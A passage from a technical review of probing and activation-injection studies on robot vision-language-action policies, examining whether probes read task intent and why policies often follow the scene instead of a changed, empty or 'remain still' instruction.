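*PAIR* also measures how much the robot's movement reveals about its task. Using 500 LIBERO-Spatial frames, with whole trajectories held out, a linear probe given only a compressed code of the actions identified which of ten tasks the robot was doing with 35.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for chance. The same kind of probe scored 87.8% on tokens that *PAIR* adds between the backbone and the action expert. Some of a task probe's accuracy on this suite may therefore come from details of the movement, and much of the rest could come from the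 layout of each scene.

### Predicting how the scene will change

A policy that has settled on the milk should have some information about what will happen next. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether its activations predict the coming change in the scene. They used 400 episodes, 100 from each of the four LIBERO suites, and averaged the embeddings of the image patches at each timestep into one vector $e_t$. The label was the change after $K$ steps:

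$$\Delta e_{t \to t+K} = e_{t+K} - e_t, \qquad K \in \{1, 3, 10, 30\}.$$

The probes were linear models and small neural networks trained on activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The data was split chronologically into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. When predicting one step ahead, the best probe for each suite had an $R^2$ between 0.09 and 0.18. At thirty steps ahead, the best $R^2$ was 0.52 on Long and Goal, 0.62 on Spatial and 0.67 on Object. Probes given activations outperformed probes given only the raw embeddings on every suite and at every horizon, although some of the winning probes received both. Middle layers gave the best results overall. The small neural networks were not significantly better than the linear probes in any of 48 comparisons.

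Molinari and colleagues' conclusion that OpenVLA has an internal world model is too strong. A world model should predict the results of different actions, but their data pairs each state with only the action taken. LIBERO episodes of the same task are also very similar, so a probe could predict the usual next change by recognising the task and its stage. Matching frames by task and timestep, as *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) does, would guard against this.

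The choice of tokens is an even bigger problem for a study of intent. Molinari and colleagues describe averaging over image patches, which in OpenVLA cannot receive any information from the instruction. The probes must therefore be predicting how similar scenes usually continue, which is closer to the scene-suggested task than to the policy's intent. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share a scene, so the probes cannot identify the task at the start.

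Probes on OpenVLA's activations beat probes on the raw embeddings, which shows that the model's processing makes future states easier to read. Molinari and colleagues also say that this comparison establishes a causal link between the model's computations and a world model, but it doesn't show whether the policy uses the prediction to choose an action. Such use is doubtful, because the evidence for a world model was weaker in the versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, which are the ones trained to do these tasks.

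### Weight, fragility and other object properties

A full carton of milk has to be lifted differently from an empty one, so a policy needs to know more than which object to pick up. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, examined whether seven VLAs, including OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, encode properties that affect how an object should be handled, and whether they adjust their movements accordingly.

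The probes covered twelve properties, five of them physical (mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size). GPT-4.1, a language model, generated the labels from the objects' names, and Xu checked the labels for seven properties against human or measured data. The images came from two collections of real robot recordings, one with 200 annotated objects and the other with 88. Xu averaged the activations separately over the object's name, each camera's image and the action tokens, and trained a probe at every layer. Xu then chose the layer by cross-validation on the training objects.

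Xu held out 20% of the objects for testing, so a probe could not just memorise that "hammer" means heavy. For a graded property such as mass, the probe predicted which of two unseen objects has more of it, where chance is 50%. For a property with $K$ categories, chance is $1/K$.

Averaged across the models, probes decoded all twelve properties above chance from every group of tokens. The object's name gave the best results for ten properties, and the action tokens gave the worst for eight. From the name, probes beat chance by 41 percentage points for semantic category and by 19 for mass and fragility. Those margins are not directly comparable, because a property with many categories has a chance level of $1/K$, which leaves a probe more room for improvement than a chance level of 50%. Sound and price are fairer comparisons for mass and fragility because they are also graded, and probes beat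 chance on them by 31 and 30 points.

Robot training seems to have weakened some of this information. For eleven of the twelve properties, probes on the object's name scored lower in the VLAs than in the vision-language models they started from. Scores fell by 10 points for fragility and 8 for mass. In the third-person camera tokens, however, the score for mass rose by 8 points.

Xu then tested whether policies use what they encode about mass. In one LIBERO task, the instruction changed from "the milk" to "the full carton of milk", and the carton's simulated mass went from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. Xu compared the ten commands after the gripper closed, using the ratio

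$$R = \frac{\bar d_{OX}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{OO} + \bar d_{XX}\right)},$$

where $\bar d_{OX}$ is the average distance between commands in the original and changed conditions, and $\bar d_{OO}$ and $\bar d_{XX}$ are the average distances between repeated runs of each. If $R$ is about 1, the change affected the commands no more than ordinary variation between runs did.

For most of the six policies tested, $R$ stayed close to 1. The exception was SmolVLA, a small VLA with an action expert, which lifted the full carton more slowly ($R$ = 1.38 for vertical movement). But it also slowed down when the instruction said "carton of milk" (1.40) or "empty carton of milk" (1.35), so the slower lift came from the new wording. When Xu made an open container visibly full, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted the heavier object faster. Mass was readable in all these policies, but none adjusted its lift to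 the weight as people do.

### Act2Answer and what its "intent probing" measures

Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, used the term "intent probing" for a layer-by-layer test of whether a policy contains the answer to a question. Their benchmark, Act2Answer, turns picture questions into robot tasks. Two pictures lie on a simulated table, the instruction is something like "Put the cube on the more smiling person", and the robot answers by moving a cube onto one of the pictures. The benchmark has 1,720 binary questions in 12 categories. The robot gets each question twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, so a policy that always chooses the left picture scores 50%.

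Policies could usually act on colour, with OpenVLA scoring 89% and π0 86%. On questions about emotions, attributes, states and counting, both scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. Magma, which was trained on both vision-language and robot data, did better on emotions (72%) but not on counting (51%).

Kachaev and colleagues used the probes to check whether the answer was missing from the network or present but unused. The label was the side of the table with the correct picture, so chance is 50%. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer of the backbone and the action part, using activations from all tokens and, in models that use denoising, from every denoising step. Accuracy was generally highest in the middle layers of the backbone and fell towards the layers used for action prediction, often to near chance.

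They summarised the drop with a retention ratio:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{\max_n\left(s_n^{\text{exp}} - c\right)}{\max_n\left(s_n^{\text{bb}} - c\right) + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $s_n^{\text{exp}}$ and $s_n^{\text{bb}}$ are the probe accuracies at layer $n$ of the action part and the backbone, $c$ is chance accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula printed in the paper repeats the action term in the denominator, which would make the ratio about 1 for every model. The version here uses the backbone term instead, which matches the paper's text and published values. For example, the ratio for π0 is $(55.4 - 50)/(65.0 - 50) = 0.36$.

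| Policy | Best probe in backbone | Best probe in action part | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.2% | 72.6% | 0.87 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | 68.0% | 65.0% | 0.82 |
| SpatialVLA | 65.7% | 62.6% | 0.78 |
| OpenVLA | 68.7% | 64.6% | 0.77 |
| SmolVLA | 63.2% | 57.7% | 0.58 |
| π0 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 0.36 |

These are the best scores over many layers, and in some action parts over many denoising steps as well, so luck probably raises them somewhat. In describing their probing method, Kachaev and colleagues also don't say how they split the episodes between training and test sets. Each pair of pictures appears twice, so if one version is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe could memorize which picture was correct and only have to locate it.

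The name "intent probing" is misleading because the probe is scored against the correct answer, regardless of what the robot chooses. If the correct answer is the smiling face and π0 puts the cube on the frowning one, a probe that predicts the smiling face counts as right. A probe for intent would have to predict the frowning face. Intent probing therefore measures knowledge available in the network.

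The choice of label also affects how to interpret the weak signal near the action. Kachaev and colleagues interpret it as a bottleneck between the model's knowledge and its actions, but a low score from a probe for the correct answer is compatible with either a weak intent or a strong intent to choose the wrong picture. Suppose the last layers of π0 perfectly encoded the picture it was about to choose and nothing else. Since π0 chooses correctly about half the time on the harder categories, the probe would score about 50% on them, even though the intent was clear.

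Labelling the same episodes by the picture the robot chose would distinguish between these possibilities. If probes for the choice became more accurate in layers closer to the action output while probes for the correct answer became less accurate, the layer where the two accuracies cross would show roughly where the policy's choice diverges from the correct answer encoded in its activations.

### When an accurate probe follows the arm

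All these results depend on the data used to fit and test the probes. The drawer experiment by Kim and colleagues showed how badly that can go wrong: probes that were accurate to a few millimetres on ordinary trajectories barely responded when only the drawer moved. To measure the response, they compare the probe's predictions $\hat q$ at the two ends of the tested range with the true positions $q$, while the robot's pose stays fixed:

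$$g = \frac{\hat q_{\text{end}} - \hat q_{\text{start}}}{q_{\text{end}} - q_{\text{start}}}.$$

A gain of 1 means the prediction moves as far as the drawer, and a gain of 0 means it doesn't move at all. The main test used 12 new simulator initialisations per task, and the average gain was below 1 in all of them for both SmolVLA and OpenVLA. The response was even weaker for turning a faucet than for opening a drawer. The probes' average error on the faucet was less than 0.08 radians on ordinary trajectories but about 0.65 radians in the controlled scenes.

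A follow-up with 32 further initialisations per task added two more models:

| Model | Average gain, drawer | Average gain, faucet |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| SmolVLA | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| OpenVLA | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| π0 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

Elapsed time and the robot's configuration were enough to predict the object's position accurately on ordinary trajectories, without any image. Probes on general-purpose image encoders such as DINOv3 had the same problem as probes on VLAs. This suggests that much of the problem comes from fitting probes to data where the arm and the object move together, because nothing in such data favours features of the drawer over those of the arm.

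Another experiment supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues replaced 36 ordinary observations in the probes' training data with 36 controlled ones at the same object positions and left the VLA frozen. The new probes had lower errors in controlled scenes and gains closer to 1, so the activations must already have contained at least some information about the object. However, the new probes were less accurate on ordinary trajectories. Kim and colleagues caution that their results can't separate the effect of unfamiliar scenes from what the network represents.

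A probe for the current target can go wrong in the same way, by following the direction of the reach.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't reliably track how well the policy performs. In a separate LIBERO experiment with a fine-tuned SmolVLA, Kim and colleagues changed the robot's starting pose but not the object's position. The probe's error fell from 38.8 to 30.7 mm, but successful runs also fell, from 106 to 52 out of 128, perhaps because the new pose also required different movements. On a stove task, the policy often succeeded even though the probe's output hardly changed when the object's state did.

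## What happens when the instruction and the scene disagree

Jiang and colleagues changed only the object named in the instruction, then let each policy act. The policies mostly went for the object they had learned to fetch from that scene, but linear probes could still read the newly named object in both policies the researchers probed.

### Four policies and a swapped target

Jiang and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, all fine-tuned on LIBERO. In each LIBERO-Object scene, they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk was visible and within reach, and the policies had seen it in training. The researchers recorded which object the arm made a committed approach to and whether it completed the task.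 They also ran both VLAs on a real robot in six scenes.

| Setting | Policy | Approached named object | Approached original object | Completed named task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
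| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The real scenes all contained the same six objects in different layouts, so the layout alone was enough for the model to move the arm to the original target.

Lack of skill doesn't explain the result in simulation. When π0.5 approached the named object, it finished the task about 88% of the time, compared with about 80% when it approached the original object. The new words also had some effect on trials where they failed to redirect the arm. With normal instructions, π0.5 completed 98.2% of LIBERO-Object tasks, but with a swapped target it completed the original task in 69.5% of trials. Approaches to the named object account for less than half of that difference.

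### A perfect probe that predicts the wrong object

In these trials, a perfect probe for the named target would correctly predict what π0.5 does about 13% of the time and what GR00T N1.7 does about 1% of the time. Always predicting the scene's original target, without using the network at all, would be right in 86.5% of trials for π0.5 and 96.5% for GR00T N1.7. The near-perfect probe accuracy that Jiang and colleagues report therefore measures how well probes identify the instructed task, and in a conflict trial it is almost no guide to which task the model executes.

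The target probe's accuracy is also weak evidence that the network did much with the request, since the probed tokens include the target's name. The researchers tested the probes on held-out samples from only 60 conditions in simulation and 36 on the real robot, and they don't say whether they held out whole scenes. This hardly matters for the target probe, because the word "milk" is the same in every scene. The scene probe can't be tested on new scenes, since a classifier has no label for a scene missing from its training data.

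Jiang and colleagues trained probes only for the named target and the scene. They could have tested for intent by labelling each trial with the object the arm approached. That test would have been informative because π0.5 followed the instruction in 13% of trials.

### How far the new words reach

The policies aren't deaf to language. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in each instruction with random nouns, or replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence. They still counted success at the original task. The results for π0.5 on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, were:

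| Benchmark | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (standard scenes) | 72.8% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

Substituting random nouns was a weaker test than it sounds. On LIBERO, the procedure replaced only names on a list of 45, which omits milk, ketchup, orange juice, alphabet soup and salad dressing. These are five of the ten LIBERO-Object targets, and their names apparently stayed in the instructions.

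To see how far a change of wording gets inside the network, the researchers used what they call an action lens. A policy's last step converts its final activations into movement commands. The lens applies the same conversion to activations from earlier layers $l$ and denoising steps $s$, which gives a rough draft of the movement at that point. For an altered instruction $q$, they measured how far the draft $\hat a_q$ was from the draft under the original instruction:

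$$D_q^{(s,l)} = \frac{1}{7H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{7}\left(\hat a_{q,h,c}^{(s,l)} - \hat a_{\text{orig},h,c}^{(s,l)}\right)^2 ,$$

where $H$ is the number of commands in the chunk and each command has seven numbers. In all four policies, random sentences generally changed the drafts most, another visible object changed them less, and an object that wasn't in the scene changed them least. The gaps usually grew over the denoising steps, which is partly to be expected because each step starts from the result of the one before. This evidence comes from a single successful rollout per model. It also measures only the size of the change, so a draft that moved towards the milk would score the same as one that moved an equal distance in a useless direction.

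Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action tokens. For action token $i$ and source token $j$, they multiplied each attention weight by the vector it lets through, added these up over all layers and heads to get $e_{ij}$, and took each source's share:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert} .$$

In π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6–27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin and 9.7% on the real robot. In GR00T N1.7, the corresponding shares were 18.5–23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%. The researchers call these contributions weak, but a quarter is a lot for a dozen or so words alongside several hundred image patches. The shares also don't match how much the instruction affects success. Replacing it with random sentences cut π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin, although the instruction's share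 was about fifteen times larger on LIBERO. The share hardly varied across the LIBERO suites, but the drop in success ranged from 15% on Long to 88% on Goal.

Jiang and colleagues plotted π0.5's instruction-token activations for the 60 conditions with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional vectors on a plane and keeps neighbours together where possible. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, the activations clustered by target in every layer they inspected. Afterwards, the first layer's activations still clustered by target, but the middle layers' clustered by scene.

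They also measured the shift. They split the activations from both versions of the model into 12 shared components and asked how well scene and target explain each component. If $R^2_S$, $R^2_T$ and $R^2_{ST}$ are the shares of variance explained by the scene, the target and both together, the part that only one of them can explain is

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{ST} - R^2_T, \qquad U_{\text{target}} = R^2_{ST} - R^2_S .$$

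After fine-tuning, $U_{\text{scene}}$ rose and $U_{\text{target}}$ fell for all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onwards.

A probe can miss this change entirely. Ridge regression can find a direction that separates the targets even when that direction accounts for little of the total variation, so "milk" can stay perfectly decodable while the scene comes to dominate the activations. This would be consistent with a policy that encodes the request but acts on the scene. However, nobody has shown that the shift causes the behaviour, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim it does.

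### Scenes that leave the choice to the words

On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen, policies usually follow an instruction that conflicts with the starting layout. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) loaded the starting layout of one task and gave the instruction for another. Two versions of GR00T N1.7 completed the instructed task in 92.0% and 96.0% of 200 episodes, almost exactly their success rates with the original instructions. They completed the layout's original task in 0.5% and 0.0%. Jang and colleagues also cite Xie and Alanwar's finding that OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, completed the swapped task in 97% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal but ignored swapped instructions on LIBERO-Object.

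How closely a model follows its instruction can therefore vary between test suites. GR00T N1.7 went for the named object in 1.3% of trials on one suite and completed the named task in more than 90% of trials on another, LIBERO-Goal. This difference is consistent with how the two suites pair scenes with tasks, since only LIBERO-Goal requires a policy to use the instruction.

Results can vary even within LIBERO-Object. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the object named in π0.5's instruction at step 0, before the arm had moved. The policy followed the switch from alphabet soup to salad dressing in 10 of 10 trials, but the reverse switch in only one of 10. An average such as 13.0% may therefore combine some switches that the policy nearly always follows with many that it almost never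 follows.

### When the images give the task away

Even when a scene allows more than one task, the images soon reveal which one the robot is doing, because its arm starts moving towards an object. Li and colleagues studied this with two LIBERO-Spatial tasks that share a layout. One black bowl is on the stove and an identical one is on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction determines which bowl the robot should put on the plate. The researchers started π0 and π0.5 on one task and switched to the other at various points.

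At each point they also trained a linear probe to predict the current task from image features alone. They computed these features with an empty instruction to exclude language information, which matters in π0 and π0.5 because their image tokens can otherwise carry information from the text.

To measure how well the new instruction gets through to the action, they defined a transmission ratio. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the policy's average action when the instruction changes from old to new, and $d^\star$ the change that would be needed to start the new task. Then

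$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Delta, d^\star\rangle}{\lVert d^\star\rVert^2} .$$

A value of 1 means the action changes as much as it should in the right direction, and 0 means it doesn't change in that direction at all. Unlike the action lens, this value measures whether the change is useful.

| Step | Switches followed, both policies | Probe accuracy without language (π0 / π0.5) | Transmission ratio (π0 / π0.5) |
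|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 of 80 | no better than chance | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 10 | 29 of 80 | 96% / 100% | 0.59 / 0.42 |
| 20 | at most 1 of 80 | above 93% | 0.41 / 0.01 |

The median step at which the gripper closed on the bowl ranged from 37 to 51, so the policies stopped responding to new instructions long before they touched anything. In π0.5, most late switches ended with the robot completing the old task. In π0, about half ended that way, and in the rest the robot completed neither task. This fits with π0's transmission ratio, which never fell to zero, so the new instruction still moved the arm partly in the right direction, but not far enough.

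Li and colleagues explain the timing with a short argument about training. Suppose that in some region of states the demonstrations always reveal the task, so the instruction $\ell$ is a function $g(\chi)$ of the state $\chi$, which includes the images and the robot's recent motion. Take any policy $\pi$ and build a deaf version that ignores the instruction there and uses the task the state implies:

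$$\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid \chi, \ell) = \pi(\cdot \mid \chi, g(\chi)) .$$

Every training example in the region has $\ell = g(\chi)$, so the two policies give the same outputs and have the same loss. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish them. LIBERO-Object is the limiting case, where the first image is enough to identify the task and the policy can ignore the instruction from the start.

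The argument proves that training permits a policy to ignore its instruction, but not that training produces such a policy. For that, Li and colleagues rely on the known tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest sufficient cue. Their best evidence for the link comes from LIBERO-Goal. When the instruction was switched after 40 steps, π0.5 followed only 7 of 48 switches to a different object, but it followed every switch that changed only the destination. Its success on destination switches began to fall at 60 steps and dropped sharply at 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl towards the old destination. Each part of the instruction therefore lost its effect at about the time the robot's motion revealed it, whereas a policy that had stopped using the instruction altogether would have failed at both kinds of switch at the same time.

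While the instruction's effect on the policy's actions collapsed, the share of attention that the action tokens gave to the instruction stayed between 92% and 120% of its starting value. When Li and colleagues artificially raised attention to the new instruction, success rose from 1.2% to at most 5.0% on switches made after the policy had committed to a task but before it grasped the object. This is direct evidence against the explanation that such failures happen because the words receive too little attention.

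The 100% accuracy at step 10 may come entirely from the way the arm has moved. A probe that relies on this movement would also predict the executed task well on these trials, but it would be detecting a choice that the robot has already begun to act on.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, had reached a similar diagnosis from behaviour. They interrupted LIBERO-Goal tasks at sampled moments and gave the instruction for each of the other nine, with ten runs per combination. Average success was 0.403 for π0.5, 0.295 for MolmoAct and 0.252 for OpenVLA-OFT, although all three completed over 90% of tasks without interruption. They propose measuring a policy's responsiveness at a state $s$ by how much the instruction $L$ reduces uncertainty about the action $A$:

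$$I_s = H_s(A) - H_s(A \mid L),$$

where $H_s$ is the entropy at that state, a measure of how spread out the possible actions are. If this quantity is zero, the policy acts the same way whatever it is told. Across models and training variants it correlated with success after a switch ($r = 0.74$). A high value is necessary for obedience but not sufficient, since words can change an action without making it the right one.

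### What holds the arm to the old task

*DERAIL* (2026) tested which part of the image keeps a policy on its original task after the instruction changes. In one experiment, OpenVLA-OFT was partway through reaching for a bowl when the instruction changed to "remain still". It lifted the bowl anyway in 20 of 20 trials. With everything except the robot and the bowl masked out of both camera views, it still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20. When the cameras kept showing the initial images, it never did. Frozen images also contradict the robot's joint readings, and that mismatch alone might disrupt the policy, so the masking result is more informative. It suggests that seeing the gripper near a bowl is enough for the policy to continue the lift, even with most of the surrounding scene removed.

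Even after the researchers fine-tuned the policy on examples that paired "remain still" with no movement, it kept moving when they gave that instruction in the middle of other tasks. In all 50 trials, the gripper ended up at least 10 cm from where it was when they gave the instruction, measured over the next 100 steps.

*DERAIL* also traced where the difference between instructions fades inside π0.5. The researchers took two moments from one run in which the robot was reaching for a wine bottle: step 10, when different instructions still produced clearly different movements, and step 25, near the bottle, when the movements had become much more alike. At each moment they kept the images, joint readings and starting noise fixed and tried four instructions. For the four resulting activation vectors $h_1,\dots,h_4$ at a given place in the network, they averaged the relative distance over the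 six pairs:

$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(h_i-h_j)}{\sqrt{\left(\mathrm{RMS}(h_i)^2+\mathrm{RMS}(h_j)^2\right)/2}} ,$$

where RMS is the root mean square over a vector's coordinates.

| Place in π0.5 | Step 10 | Step 25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, object words | 0.782 | 0.740 | 0.95 |
| Backbone, final text token | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.90 |
| Action expert, first denoising step | 0.250 | 0.039 | 0.16 |
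| Action expert, last denoising step | 0.737 | 0.141 | 0.19 |

The object words differ between instructions, so their representations would remain distinct even if the network did nothing with them. The final text token is better evidence because it is the same symbol in all four cases, and its representation can differ only through information it receives by attention. The tasks remained almost as distinct near the bottle as before at this token too, but more than 80% of the separation disappeared in the action expert.

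*DERAIL* concludes that the distinction is lost during action generation. The evidence is suggestive but thin, since the detailed tracing covers eight selected states and the table compares only two of them. Part of the result also follows from the choice of states, because when four instructions produce nearly the same movement, their activations have to become similar somewhere before the output. The experiment adds that they were not yet similar at the end of the backbone. It also measures distance rather than decodability, so a linear probe might still separate the four tasks in the expert even when their activations lie close together.

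The backbone of π0.5 still distinguishes the requested tasks when the arm's movements no longer differ between them, so a probe on the backbone is poorly placed to detect that the arm isn't following the instruction. The loss of this distinction after the backbone agrees with the weak signal that Kachaev and colleagues found in the action part of π0.

### A task that nobody asked for

A robot may act even without an executable instruction, in which case there is no instructed task for a probe to find. Jang and colleagues tested this with six fine-tuned models on LIBERO-Goal, using 200 starting layouts for each. They counted a robot as not starting only if its gripper stayed within 5 cm and touched nothing, and the robot completed no task. With an empty instruction, no model met that standard in any episode.

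| Model | Success with original instruction | Completed some task with empty instruction | What it did most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7 (Jang and colleagues' version) | 92.5% | 63.0% | Put the wine bottle on the rack or turned on the stove |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA's version) | 96.0% | 43.5% | Put the bowl on top of the cabinet |
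| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | Went to the stove and touched it |

This changes how to read low scores on LIBERO-Goal with missing or meaningless instructions, such as the 5.8% for π0.5 with a blank prompt in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. In Jang and colleagues' test, π0.5 completed the task the benchmark was checking in only 9.0% of episodes, but it completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 94.0%. The policy was still competent, but it usually did a different task from the one being checked. This may also explain some of the collapse under random sentences that Jiang and colleagues report on the same suite.

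The two versions of GR00T also moved in every episode when given impossible requests ("eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red"), and they completed some task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes. Both had followed valid swapped instructions more than nine times out of ten. The instruction therefore determined which task the robot attempted when the named task was feasible, but not whether it acted.

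Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction didn't stop any of the six models either. Jang and colleagues then trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or random. It stopped completing tasks on such inputs, but when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, it still completed some task in 66–70% of episodes. It had apparently learned to recognise inputs that don't look like tasks.

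These episodes would suit a probe for intent, because the outcome from a single starting layout often changed with the random noise in the action generator. To predict the executed task before the arm moved, a probe would have to read activations that the noise had affected. In π0.5, those are in the action expert, since the backbone doesn't receive the noise.

### Making the words count again

LIBERO-CF (2026), a benchmark that gives alternative feasible instructions in fixed scenes, also found that policies often complete the familiar task. It proposed a remedy called counterfactual action guidance. Jang and colleagues describe the method as comparing the policy's predictions with and without the instruction, then using the difference to strengthen the instruction's effect. Such methods need no new training, but they can only amplify an effect the instruction already has on the prediction.

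Two related methods, both tested on instructions that change in mid-task, show how much this limit matters. Li and colleagues pushed π0.5's action away from what it would do under the old instruction. One step setting after the policies had stopped responding reliably, at step 12, this worked in 8 or 9 of 20 trials, but at every later step they tested it worked at most once in 20. *DERAIL* first identifies tasks whose demonstrated paths pass close to the gripper, then corrects the action:

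$$a_{\text{final}} = a_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_{j}\frac{1}{d_j}\left(a_{\text{new}} - a_j\right),$$

where $a_{\text{new}}$ is the action under the new instruction, $a_j$ the action under the instruction for interfering task $j$, $d_j$ the gripper's distance from that task's paths, and $\lambda$ the strength of the correction. On a benchmark built in the CALVIN simulator, this raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6% for switches between steps 15 and 21. For switches between steps 21 and 27 it reached only 14.2%.

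Li and colleagues also tried moving the robot's arm after a late switch. A scripted controller carried it to a place from which the policy had previously completed the new task, then handed control back. Success on the two-bowl pair rose from 1.2% to 93.1% for π0.5 and from 0% to 93.1% for π0, with no change to either network. They take this as evidence that the robot's state determines the task. But the policy also received the new instruction each time, so the experiment doesn't show that the state would override an instruction that still named the old bowl.

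Training on switches has a more lasting effect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated episodes, most of which had the instruction change partway through. The model then followed 87.5% of switches, up from 1.2% before fine-tuning. They used ordinary imitation learning and didn't change the architecture, which supports their claim that the original model failed because of its training data, not its capacity. But they trained and tested on the same two tasks.

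Chen and colleagues tested more broadly but found smaller gains. They generated short movements linking one task to another and trained π0.5 on them, which raised success after a switch on LIBERO-Goal by 8.8 points. Further training on the policy's own successful switches brought the gain to about 10 points. On a real robot in a kitchen scene, they report 73% success, compared with 33% for a policy fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations, although the five individual switches they list average 84% and 40%.

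## Copying activations from one task into another

Activation injection tests whether the information in a policy's activations affects what the robot does, which a probe can't show. A researcher records the activations while the robot does one task, writes them over the policy's activations while it does another, and watches where the arm goes. If the arm switches to the recorded task, the injected activations must help control its behaviour, because nothing else about the run has changed. It is hard to tell whether they encode the choice of task or only the resulting movement.

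In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang ran this test on five VLAs and concluded that the policies store movements tied to places on the table. Their appendices also contain good evidence that the goal is represented separately from these movements, earlier in the network.

### Recording one task and replaying it in another

Suppose task A is putting the milk in the basket and task B is doing the same with the ketchup. The researcher lets the policy complete A and stores the activations $H_t^{A,(\ell)}$ of the chosen layers $\ell$ at every timestep $t$. The robot then starts on B, with B's scene and B's instruction. At each timestep the network computes as usual up to layer $\ell$, where the researcher's code replaces its activations with the recorded ones:

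$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)} .$$

The remaining layers finish the calculation, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats with new camera images. Grant and colleagues call A the source task and B the destination task.

The main experiment on π0.5 overwrote the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18 layers (numbered from 0), at all 50 action tokens. The backbone still processed B's images and words. If B lasted longer than the recording, which happened in fewer than 5% of episodes, the policy finished the episode without copied activations.

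If the injected activations encode the goal "pick up the milk", the arm should go to the milk wherever it is in B's scene. If they encode a movement, the arm should go to where the milk was in A.

| Policy | Episodes | Destination task completed | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
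| X-VLA (about 0.9 billion parameters) | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8%* |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7%* |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

*Measured from the gripper's velocity, on the episodes with saved trajectories.

π0.5 almost never completed the destination task, and it followed the source task's trajectory in 99.6% of episodes. The overwritten activations clearly control what the arm does. The figure says less about places versus objects, because about four fifths of the episodes apparently come from LIBERO-Goal, for which the paper gives a count of 1,614. All ten Goal tasks share one kitchen, so the place where A's object used to be is also where it is now.

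### What the override rate counts

The override rate measures how often the robot's actions resemble the source task more than the destination task. At each timestep, the researchers compared the action under injection, $a_t^{\text{inj}}$, with the action recorded in the source run and the action from a normal run of the destination task:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}) .$$

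The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A positive $\Delta_t$ therefore means that the arm is moving more like A. When the two cosines differ by no more than 0.05, the step counts as a tie, and the main figures leave ties out:

$$\text{override rate} = \Pr\left[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\middle|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\right] .$$

The formula counts timesteps, although the paper usually reports the rate as a share of episodes.

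Leaving out ties makes no difference for π0.5, where they are 0.3% of steps. For X-VLA they are 60%, so its 99.8% rate covers only about 40% of its steps. With ties included, X-VLA's rate by the same measure is 39.5%, close to the result of counting every tie as a failure to override.

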